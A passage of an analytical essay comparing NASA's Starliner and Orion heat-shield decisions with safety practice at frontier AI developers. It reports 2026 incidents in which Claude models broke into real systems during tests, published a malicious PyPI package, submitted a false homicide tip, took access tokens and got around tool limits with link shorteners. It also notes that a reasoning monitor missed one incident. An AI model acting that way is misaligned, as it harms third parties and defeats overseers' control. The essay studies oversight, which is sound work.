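Crew Dragon is the obvious comparison for any claim that fixed-price contracts caused Starliner's problems, because NASA bought it in the same year, under the same kind of contract, for $1.6 billion less. SpaceX also missed the 2017 date and, according to the inspector general, had its own technical problems during development. But Dragon carried astronauts and won certification in 2020, and it had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to the auditors' count.

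So the contract alone cannot explain what went wrong, and NASA made similar mistakes without such a contract on the Shuttle, which it owned and had helped to design. The difference between Boeing and SpaceX probably has more to do with their engineering and with how NASA treated them. NASA trusted Boeing because of its long history, so it looked less closely at Starliner, which turned out to need more attention. SpaceX also benefited from practice, because its cargo Dragon had been flying to the station since 2012, eight years before the first crew.

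Two vehicles are a very small sample for this comparison, and 12 safe missions are still compatible with a risk of up to 22 per cent per flight. NASA's limited knowledge could be a weakness in both programmes, even though it has so far mattered in only one. Isaacman seemed to have this in mind when he told a reporter who asked about SpaceX that the depth of NASA's scrutiny should depend on the danger, regardless of a contractor's past success. He also spoke of "lost muscle memory" in the agency's engineering. Two weeks earlier he had told staff that NASA relied too heavily on outsourced engineers, echoing Howard McCurdy's 1989 diagnosis. The June 2026 audit warned that staff shortages could weaken oversight further.

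### Flying again

In November 2025 NASA cut Boeing's order from six flights to four, with an option on the other two, and decided that the next flight would carry only cargo. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* covered the safety panel's public meeting in June 2026. Kent Rominger, another former astronaut on the panel, said that NASA had clarified who was responsible for what during missions, and that NASA and Boeing had both changed some leaders. Engineers had closed 22 of 28 anomalies from the crewed flight, but the overheating in the doghouses still constrained the next launch.

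On 28 September 2026 NASA and Boeing announced a new plan to launch the cargo flight, Starliner-1, in December or January and a crew commanded by Woody Hoburg in mid-2028. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) put the extra cost to NASA at $359 million, for further upgrades and certifying a new rocket. NASA still wants a second vehicle, partly because SpaceX intends to retire Crew Dragon around 2030 and private companies are planning new stations for the years after that. The investigators had said that a similar motive led to too much tolerance of risk. By early December 2026 Starliner-1 had not flown, and the launch tracker Next Spaceflight listed it for no earlier than 14 January 2027.

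Boeing has added thermal barriers and parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and new software will fire the thrusters less often. These changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F in ground tests. Starliner-1 will show whether they work in orbit, where the problem appeared during the two earlier test flights.

But it will fly with the old poppet design. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reported that NASA and Boeing will finish modifying the service module's thruster valves only after that flight. Under the current plan, the new valves will therefore first fly with astronauts aboard. Ground tests can do much to qualify them, and Isaacman has promised that no crew will fly until the propulsion system is fully qualified.

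## The Orion heat shield, 2022–2026

While NASA was dealing with Starliner's thrusters, it also had to decide whether to fly a crew with another part that had gone wrong on an uncrewed flight. Orion is the capsule that carries astronauts to the Moon and back in the Artemis programme. On Artemis I, in late 2022, it flew uncrewed around the Moon, and pieces of its heat shield broke away during the return. In April 2026 NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in an Orion with a heat shield of the same design.

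### How the shield works

Orion comes back from the Moon at nearly 25,000 miles per hour, about 40 per cent faster than a Crew Dragon returning from the space station. Its heat shield, a shallow dish 16.5 feet across, covers the base of the capsule. The shield has to withstand almost 5,000°F and has no backup.

The heat shield's outer material, Avcoat, is an epoxy resin containing silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. It protects the capsule by ablation, wearing away as it heats up and taking heat with it. Marín (2026), in *Artemisa II*, compares the process to sweating. Heat breaks down the resin, leaving a crust of char and releasing gases that carry much of the heat away. The gases have to escape through the char, so the material must be permeable.

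On the Apollo capsules, workers injected Avcoat into a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells. Workers also filled a honeycomb by hand for Orion's first test flight in 2014. For Artemis I, NASA switched to 186 Avcoat blocks that workers bonded to a carbon-fibre structure. Lockheed Martin, which led the shield's development, said the blocks took a quarter of the time to apply and saved money, according to David.

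### What came back in December 2022

Artemis I returned by a skip entry. Orion dipped into the upper atmosphere to lose speed, used its lift to climb back out, and then made its final descent. The skip lets Orion fly farther after it first meets the atmosphere, which gives controllers more choice about where it lands. Orion splashed down close to its recovery ship. The cabin temperature had stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit.

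Engineers then found that the char had cracked and come off in chunks at more than 100 places, leaving some holes over an inch deep. NASA's inspector general pointed out in *NASA’s Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) that the chunks also formed a trail of debris that could have made a parachute fail. Three of the four bolts that had joined the capsule to its service module had also melted more than expected, because NASA's model of their heating contained an error. If hot gas got past a bolt, it could break up the capsule.

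### Finding the cause

Investigators took about 200 samples from the shield and studied readings from the pressure sensors, strain gauges and thermometers inside it. They also ran 121 heating tests. The most useful clue was that a small part of the Avcoat, which happened to be more permeable than the rest, had not cracked.

NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat between Orion's two dips into the atmosphere. The heating outside had eased, so permeable char formed more slowly, but heat already in the material kept producing gas. Pressure from the trapped gas cracked the outer layer.

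Before the flight, NASA had tested Avcoat for a skip entry, but with much more intense heating than Orion met. That heating quickly produced permeable char, which let the gas escape, so the tests were easier on the material than the flight was. Thiokol's ground firings had similarly been easier on the O-rings because workers had smoothed the putty first. After NASA improved its arc jet, a machine that blasts samples with extremely hot gas, engineers could reproduce the milder heating and the cracks. They also heated a test block that was permeable in only one half, which helped confirm the explanation.

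The evidence about the cause is good because the comparison within one shield and the laboratory tests agree. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) reports that Amit Kshatriya, who ran NASA's Moon to Mars programme, blamed "a lot of little links in the error chain", including changes to the Avcoat recipe and knowledge lost since Apollo.

### Seventeen months without a photograph

NASA said little about the damage at first. An early release, *Analysis Confirms Successful Artemis I Moon Mission, Reviews Continue*, said the rocket and capsule were ready to carry astronauts. In March 2023 Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, told reporters that more char had come off than expected but that the shield had "a significant amount of margin leftover". NASA had released no photographs of the holes when its inspector general first made them public on 1 May 2024, almost seventeen months after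 the landing.

NASA's managers acknowledged that the problem was serious. Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places* reported that five days before the photographs appeared, Kshatriya had said that understanding the shield was the biggest risk for Artemis II. But an outside engineer could not have told from NASA's statements whether the shield had lost flakes or chunks. In October 2024 NASA announced that it had found the root cause but declined to say what it was. It explained the cause on 5 December, the same day it announced what it would do about Artemis II.

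### Replace the shield or change the path

Workers had finished bonding the Artemis II shield in July 2020, more than two years before Artemis I flew. Its Avcoat was even less permeable than the first shield's. *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna 2026) explains that NASA chose the less permeable Avcoat because it made the bond between shield and capsule easier to test. Replacing the shield might have delayed the mission by a year or more.

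According to The Space Review, Kshatriya saw two possible remedies, which were to change the material or to change the conditions during re-entry. NASA decided to change the conditions for Artemis II and the material for later missions. Orion would descend more steeply and make a shorter skip, which NASA called a "lofted entry". This would reduce the time at high temperature from 20 minutes to 13, according to Marín. NASA moved the launch to April 2026 (NASA, 2024), a delay that also gave engineers time to work on the capsule's life-support system.

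The auditors had warned in May that a new path might make the char loss worse or cause failures nobody had seen before. They recommended that NASA understand the root cause before launching a crew. NASA answered that it now understood the cause and could therefore predict how the shield would behave on a different path.

Paul Hill, a former head of mission operations at NASA, led a three-month independent review of the investigation in 2024, and his team agreed with its finding on the cause. Hill was also a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, and in 2026 he presented the panel's assessment of the Artemis II shield. He knew the subject thoroughly, but he had already reviewed the investigation, so NASA was not getting a fresh opinion.

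Engineers also calculated that if they were wrong about the cracks and a whole block came off, the carbon-fibre structure underneath would hold and the crew would survive. This was the more important argument for flying because it did not depend on predicting cracks correctly. It is weaker than it seems, though, because low permeability affected blocks all over the shield, and parts that share a cause of failure can fail together, as Challenger's two O-rings did.

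### Camarda and Olivas

Charles Camarda, a heat shield specialist and former astronaut, flew on Discovery in July 2005, when a large piece of foam broke off the tank. On 8 January 2026 he attended a meeting about Orion at NASA headquarters. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda (2026) writes that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, began by saying that the decision to fly was final. Camarda had one day beforehand to read hundreds of pages, and he says NASA did not let him present his own case.

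Camarda objected most strongly to the Crack Indicator Tool, the model NASA used to judge when Avcoat might crack. Engineers had calibrated it on flat samples four to six inches wide. It could identify conditions in which a crack might start, but not predict how the crack would grow or when a chunk would break off a curved shield 16.5 feet across. Camarda also wrote that permeability varied more than a thousandfold within a single block, which made it nearly impossible to calculate the gas pressure. He compared the tool with Crater, the equation that Boeing's engineers had used far beyond the range of its test data during Columbia's last flight. He exaggerates how far, giving a factor of 6,000 where the Columbia board found 400, but he is right that a model cannot be called conservative if it leaves out the process that causes the failure.

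Camarda also found signs that NASA could have known about the problem earlier. Avcoat had cracked and shed pieces in an arc-jet test in 2019, three years before Artemis I. When he raised this at the meeting, Kshatriya replied that "Hindsight is 20/20". Camarda writes that engineers at Johnson Space Center had formally dissented from the switch from honeycomb to blocks, and that managers had dismissed their objection. Apollo's engineers had preferred the honeycomb because its walls stopped cracks from spreading.

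Camarda's most testable objection concerned timing. A chart in an internal NASA report showed that 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large pieces had broken off during the first dip into the atmosphere, before the skip could have trapped any gas. He concluded that a different path "would do little" to protect Artemis II.

Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who had helped repair a Shuttle's heat protection in orbit, reviewed the same investigation and came to support the flight. He told Krishna that Camarda was "100 percent accurate" that NASA didn't fully understand the physics. But the analysis of a missing block persuaded him that the crew would survive even if the predictions about cracking were wrong. Camarda was unimpressed by the evidence that the structure would hold, which included a torch test he called a "Hail Mary". The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether NASA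 had to predict the damage or only show that the capsule could survive it.

They also had very different access. Olivas said he could go anywhere, see anything and have independent tests done for him. NASA redacted almost all of the review team's final report, according to Camarda, so other specialists could not check who was right.

In Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, estimated the chance that the shield would fail at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. He thought the mission would probably succeed, but objected that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew.

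### Nine sites instead of 103

Artemis II astronauts Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen splashed down off San Diego on 10 April 2026. NASA (2026) soon reported that the shield had lost far less char than on Artemis I, and in smaller pieces. In October it reported nine char loss sites, compared with 103 on Artemis I. The bolts showed none of the wear seen on the earlier flight. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reported that engineers were still analysing samples and X-ray scans, and comparing laser measurements of the shield from before and after the flight.

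At the safety panel's meeting around the start of September, Hill said the new path had reduced the distance Orion could fly after meeting the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775. An Ars Technica report, *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), gives the second figure in "miles", but it is also in nautical miles. The limit, which Kshatriya had also given in 2024, equals 3,287 kilometres or about 2,040 ordinary miles. This 63 per cent reduction in range left controllers less freedom to avoid bad weather at the landing site, and NASA had to give up about half of each launch window.

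### What the flight proved

The safe landing is very little evidence that NASA was right to launch. Even if Pope's most pessimistic figure was correct, the crew had an 80 per cent chance of coming home. Orion's block shield has now survived two returns from the Moon, which is compatible with a failure risk of up to 78 per cent per flight.

The number of char loss sites is much more informative, because people had made conflicting predictions about it. Before the re-entry, Hu told Krishna to expect some char loss, but less than on Artemis I because of the new path. Camarda expected the new path to make little difference. The damage fell by a factor of ten. Better material cannot explain the drop, since the second shield was less permeable and should have done worse on the old path.

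If the percentages in Camarda's chart applied to all 103 sites, and the new path prevented every loss after the first dip but none during it, about 41 to 46 sites would have remained. Engineers found nine, so the new path probably reduced the early losses as well. The steeper entry may have heated the surface fast enough to form permeable char sooner. That would fit NASA's findings from its ground tests, but it would also mean that Camarda was right to doubt the simpler explanation that gas built up only between the dips.

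NASA's model of the cause therefore passed a real test, though not a very demanding one. Hu did not say how many sites he expected, so NASA could also have counted a fall to 50 sites as a success. The flight also did not show that anyone can predict how large a piece will break off, and Camarda's central complaint was that no one can.

A fair judgment of the decision depends on what NASA knew before launch. It had a well-supported explanation for the damage, laboratory tests that reproduced it, and an analysis suggesting that the crew could survive the loss of a block. It had not flight-tested the new reentry path, and the first test carried four people. If the analysis of the structure was right, the risk was much lower than Pope's range and the decision was defensible. But a risk anywhere near that range was not worth taking to avoid a year or two of delay. The landing cannot settle how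 large the risk was, because no block was lost and so the structure was not tested without one.

### Compared with the O-rings and the foam

The Shuttle and Orion cases both began with unexpected damage to a vehicle that came home safely, and Camarda thought NASA was repeating the mistakes that had destroyed two Shuttles. But NASA kept launching Shuttles while it came to treat burned O-rings and missing foam as normal. After Artemis I, it flew no Orion for more than three years, worked out why the char had come off, and changed the conditions that caused it. NASA is also changing the material, although it could easily have declared nine sites acceptable and left the design alone.

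NASA deserves somewhat less credit for the wait than this suggests, because it also had to fix other faults in Orion, including in its batteries and life support. NASA also kept preparing the vehicle while the argument continued. It mounted the capsule on its rocket in October 2025, so by the time Camarda came to headquarters in January, changing the shield would have meant taking the vehicle apart. Bryan O'Connor and Chris Scolese had at least been able to vote against the 2006 Shuttle launch at the meeting that decided it.

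In his best comparison, Camarda argues that launching only on warm days would not have been enough after Challenger, and that NASA was right to redesign the joint. The statisticians' O-ring estimates support him, because they show that a limit on operations can remove most of a danger and still leave too much for a vehicle that flies regularly. NASA used the lofted entry roughly as such a limit, for one mission, and said that Orion would need the full skip to return from lunar landings.

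### Artemis III

The safety panel was fairly comfortable with Artemis II. In its annual report of 25 February 2026, it expressed "confidence in NASA's disciplined handling of known technical risks". It was much more worried about Artemis III, then planned as the first crewed landing on the Moon since 1972, and called that mission "high risk".

SpacePolicyOnline reported in *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* that the panel objected to a "stacking of firsts". The crew would land near the Moon's south pole, where nobody had been, using new spacesuits and a version of SpaceX's Starship that did not yet exist. The lander would have to refuel in space, which no Starship had done. None of Starship's 11 test flights had reached orbit. Each new step could fail by itself, and a failure far from Earth would leave the crew with few means of escape. The panel doubted that the lander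 could be ready within the next few years and warned NASA not to put the schedule ahead of reducing the risk.

Two days later Isaacman changed the plan. Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practise meeting, and perhaps docking with, one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin were developing. The first landing would move to Artemis IV in 2028. "We didn't go right to Apollo 11," he said. According to The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* (2026), the change answered the panel's criticism but was also practical, since no lander would have been ready for a crew in 2027. Isaacman also wanted to launch roughly every ten months instead of every three years, so that teams would stay in practice. More frequent flights would give NASA more of the repetition it has always lacked, but leave engineers less time to study one flight before the next.

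The new plan postpones testing the improved heat shield at the speed of a return from the Moon. NASA intends to use more permeable Avcoat from Artemis III onwards, but that mission will return from Earth orbit and so re-enter the atmosphere much more slowly. Unless NASA adds an uncrewed flight, the new material's first return from the Moon will be on Artemis IV, with astronauts aboard.

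## NASA's warning signs at frontier AI developers, 2022–2026

Since 2022, people worried about AI have said that frontier AI developers are repeating NASA's mistakes. Such a claim is much easier to make than to support. For example, Charles Camarda saw in Orion's heat shield a repeat of the problems with Challenger's O-rings and Columbia's foam, yet the shield came back from the Moon with only nine damaged spots.

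Raymond Arnold, who helps run the web forum LessWrong, posted notes that year on high-reliability organizations and what AI companies might learn from them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, opened a discussion of organizational risks with the loss of Challenger. The center argued that engineers understand AI models far less well than rockets or reactors, and that the habits of high-reliability organizations would help but not be enough. It also mistakenly cited Challenger as proof that disasters can happen without competitive pressure, reasoning that the space race had faded by 1986. NASA was competing with Ariane for satellite customers at the time and had scheduled 15 flights for that year.

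Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Diane Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance to AI in a 2025 essay. Willison (2025) quoted it when discussing prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. Rehberger argued that companies let models take consequential actions even though the models do not reliably follow instructions. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, the companies relax or drop human checks. They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". NASA's managers made the same mistake when they took 24 safe flights as evidence that the shuttle was safe.

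The 2026 essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* made the most specific accusation, against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It contrasts Anthropic with an Apollo programme that skipped no step. That account of Apollo is hard to reconcile with the countdown rehearsal of January 1967, which went ahead although nobody had signed the list of conditions for starting it, so the charges against Anthropic have to be judged without the contrast.

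Any company that ships a product on schedule despite known faults somewhat resembles NASA in 1985. Investigators could identify a pattern at NASA because they had the written requirement, evidence of repeated breaches, and managers' reasons for continuing. Outsiders can often see the faults in AI developers' products but seldom learn why the developers went ahead despite them.

### The incidents of summer 2026

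On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organizations had noticed before Anthropic told them.

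Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations. This time the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in the institute's cyber testing at the time but no longer is.

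### The police tip and the October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, dealt with milder behaviour. In the case that drew most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude filled it in, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account.

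Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. The company thought Claude was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone. If so, much of the fault lies with the people who ran it on random live websites with an incomplete list of prohibitions.

The other cases look more like misbehaviour by the models. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for an analysis. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, spotted a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings of a local government's property map and queried the server behind it directly. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, it also got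 data from a state agency without paying the fee. In other cases Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic called most of this "persistence", meaning that a model unable to finish a task as given works around a restriction when it should stop.

The timing matters as much as the behaviour. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates the first notice to the police to 7 October. Anthropic's report gives 8 October, when its technical review was complete and it met with the police. Anthropic published the report the next day. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had been unaware of the tip. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never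 forwarded to investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable".

Ten days is a reasonable time to complete a review before a public report, but Anthropic could have asked the police to disregard the tip without waiting for the review. The 72 days are more troubling, because for 60 of them Anthropic had already said publicly that its models were reaching real systems during tests. By 9 September it had searched about 481 million transcripts, the logs of what its models had done, including many from tests unrelated to security. It had found no further case as serious as the break-ins. An outsider cannot tell whether the search missed the police tip or found it and Anthropic considered it too minor to report.

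Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, also reported that Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic said access would stay off until it had confirmed that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". NASA grounded the Shuttle on similar terms after faults that everybody recognized as dangerous, whereas Anthropic, to its credit, acted on cases that it described as having "minimal real-world impact".

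The suspension would not have stopped the researcher's statistics project, however, because that was ordinary internal work and not an evaluation. For such work, Anthropic is relying on a move to more tightly contained systems and on new blocking software. The software stopped all the described cases in Anthropic's tests, but cases its designers have not seen will be a harder test.

Most of what follows concerns Anthropic, because it has published a good deal about its own failures. Fortune's article mentions six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September. In May, during a security test, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. According to Bot Mutiny, Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, though Google said the model had stopped each time. Ranking developers by known incidents would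 therefore penalise those that report them.

### An experimental system treated as routine

After NASA declared the Shuttle operational, it removed instruments and protective equipment that its engineers still needed. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it ran a poorly understood model with fewer checks because using it had become routine.

The summer's tests fit that description fairly well. Testers had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks, which is normal when measuring what a model can do. The main protection left was the barrier between the model and the internet, and nobody confirmed that it was there. The oldest of the break-ins dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic's response of 31 August, reported several more misconfigurations that models had used in the company's own test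 environments, though none had led to harm outside them. Since these failures occurred in different environments, I would call this a documented weakness in how testers handled powerful models.

There is less evidence that developers treat the models as routine when they release them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's published report on testing) for Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic urged the model's first users not to deploy it without monitoring. Rehberger's charge that companies are dropping human checks may well be right about many products, but showing a pattern would require figures on how many checks they have dropped, and where.

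AI developers can also record nearly everything a model does and rerun it from any point in that record with the evidence changed, whereas NASA could not launch Challenger again at 60°F to see what would happen. Anthropic did such reruns for the PyPI incident. Making it clearer that the network was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

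They have repetition too, but it helps less than one might expect. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which involved six runs, or one in 23,500. If the danger had been spread evenly, a thousand test runs would have had only a 4 per cent chance of revealing it, but it was concentrated in particular situations. When Anthropic built a replica of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. A carrier crew's thousand settings a day covered the conditions it would meet at sea, whereas a developer can run millions of tests without including the situation that leads to harm.

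### Known faults accepted because nothing bad followed

Showing normalization of deviance requires a fault that the developer recorded, a standard that the fault violated, and signs that people accepted the fault because earlier instances had been harmless.

In its September assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic blamed recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. Claude Fable 5, for example, had talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of these "known alignment failure modes" could be. NASA's managers had similarly known about foam strikes before the loss of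 Columbia in 2003 but underestimated how severe the consequences could be.

Anthropic had measured something close to the October fault. According to the notes on the Mythos Preview system card, monitoring had found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses, which could still be nearly 100 in every million.

Unlike NASA, which flew the same foam for two decades, Anthropic has kept changing its models, and most of the measured faults have declined. In one test, models continued a response that testers had started. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In later tests based on the summer's incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5 in the PyPI replica. Anthropic called the remaining rates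 concerning.

Whether 30 per cent is acceptable depends on a standard, and I know of no published limit on how often a Claude model may act recklessly in such a test. This weakens the comparison with NASA, whose Shuttle specification allowed no debris and no burned O-rings, so anybody could see that it was breaking its own rule. The high rate also comes from a scenario designed to provoke the behaviour, with the usual safeguards off. The known faults are therefore a documented pattern, but their acceptance because they had caused no harm only resembles what happened at NASA. The October suspension weakens even that resemblance, since a company that judged faults purely by their results would have left internet access on.

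Two details of the September assessment are nevertheless worrying. In July Anthropic had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept stating in its written reasoning that the network was simulated. Six weeks later the company withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the model's own account. It also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, but the monitor missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the same reasoning as true. Challenger's second O-ring was a similarly poor backup, because the conditions that made the first ring fail could also make the second fail.

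Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the network was real and had no solution within the permitted scope, but it has since added one. NASA also tested the foam against a wing panel after the accident, though Anthropic's warning came without any deaths.

### Release dates and safety thresholds

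Everyone in the industry works under time pressure, so pressure alone proves little. Stronger evidence would be a record of a developer shortening a test, loosening a limit or setting aside a finding to meet a deadline.

The 2026 essay on Apollo reports that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed that the company had used the model, under time pressure, to debug the software that was evaluating it. The card acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it, and called this "a risk we are actively monitoring". The essay also says that nobody independently checked the affected software, though an outsider could hardly know that. But the company itself admitted the time pressure, and a release decision depends on that software. This is a single documented case, with no sign that it changed the result.

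The essay also says Anthropic missed a deadline it had set itself. The company's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3. It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but according to the essay, the company had still not defined ASL-4 in April 2026. NASA, by contrast, required a signed waiver to fly without meeting a requirement.

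Developers have loosened thresholds as well as missed them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to allow itself, under certain conditions, to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The following month, about a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) by employees with access to the systems that process them. There are reasonable arguments for both changes, since a company that holds back alone may achieve little and insiders are very hard to stop. But NASA also had good arguments in 2005 for replacing worst-case debris estimates with best estimates, and it too made them only when the old standard had become inconvenient. The timing of Anthropic's change is suspicious, but outsiders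 cannot tell whether the launch date influenced it without seeing the internal discussions.

There is also good evidence that safety concerns can delay a schedule. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed or paused some training and releases, though neither stopped entirely. These were significant sacrifices. But most of what is known about them dates from after models had attacked real targets, and NASA was also willing to stop once a danger was plain. We would learn more from decisions made shortly before a release about a fault that had not yet hurt anybody.

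### Who has to prove what

On the night before Challenger's launch, missing data counted in favour of flying. The corresponding question for an AI developer is what it does by default when nobody knows whether a model is safe.

According to the essay on Apollo, the burden of proof at AI companies falls on those who want to delay a release. Its evidence, that companies release models even when system cards record researchers' concerns, is weak. NASA launched Discovery in 2006 over two written objections, after the administrator had heard them and given his reasons, and hardly anyone would call that a repeat of Challenger. A published concern does not even show that anybody objected to the release, still less that managers demanded proof of danger.

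Several formal rules rightly place the burden of proof on those who claim a system is safe. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for ASL-3, and it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic (2025) later argued in a pilot risk report that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage. The company thus took on the burden of showing that they were safe, although people were already using them. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot resolve an alert in that time, the system pauses automatically.

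Rules like these are worth having, but NASA's rules were also sound on 27 January 1986, the evening before the Challenger launch. The burden of proof shifted during a conversation that night, and the public knows this only because a presidential commission questioned the participants. Investigators also needed interviews to learn of the same complaint about Starliner.

No comparable testimony about a decision to release a frontier model is public. System cards record what a developer tested and concluded, but usually not who argued for a delay, what evidence that person had to produce, or whether anybody withdrew an objection because it seemed hopeless. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, may get closer to such testimony because its agreement with Anthropic lets it interview employees and lets them share confidential information. But METR is investigating the break-ins,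 and it could explain those thoroughly without learning how the company decided to release the models involved.

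## Which NASA safeguards could work at AI developers

AI developers could adopt four safeguards from NASA: a technical authority with its own budget and control of waivers, verification by outsiders before launch, a formal path for dissent, and prompt declaration of mishaps and close calls. NASA had versions of each that failed, usually because the people checking the work depended on the programme for money or could not stop anything. Developers already have parts of all four, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would do more.

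### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes any problems.

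The companies did not agree on dates until December. Each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

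Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions open.

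### Control of waivers

A technical authority can restrain a programme only if it owns the requirements and does not depend on the programme for funding. NASA has found this hard to sustain. The *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) shows that fifteen years after Columbia the agency was still identifying which technical authority posts had independent funding and where the gaps were. Waivers also stay in force after the reasoning behind them no longer applies. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that more than 36 per cent of the waivers for the Shuttle's most critical parts had not been reviewed in ten years.

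AI developers have internal safety bodies, but executives can overrule them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy of the same year gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board had to approve any changes they proposed to the policy.

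NASA's administrator can overrule the technical authorities too, as Michael Griffin in effect did in 2006, so the main difference is at lower levels of the organization. A NASA project manager who wants to depart from an engineering standard has to ask someone outside the project. At Anthropic, under the 2025 policy, the people who judged whether a model met the standard could also propose a new one.

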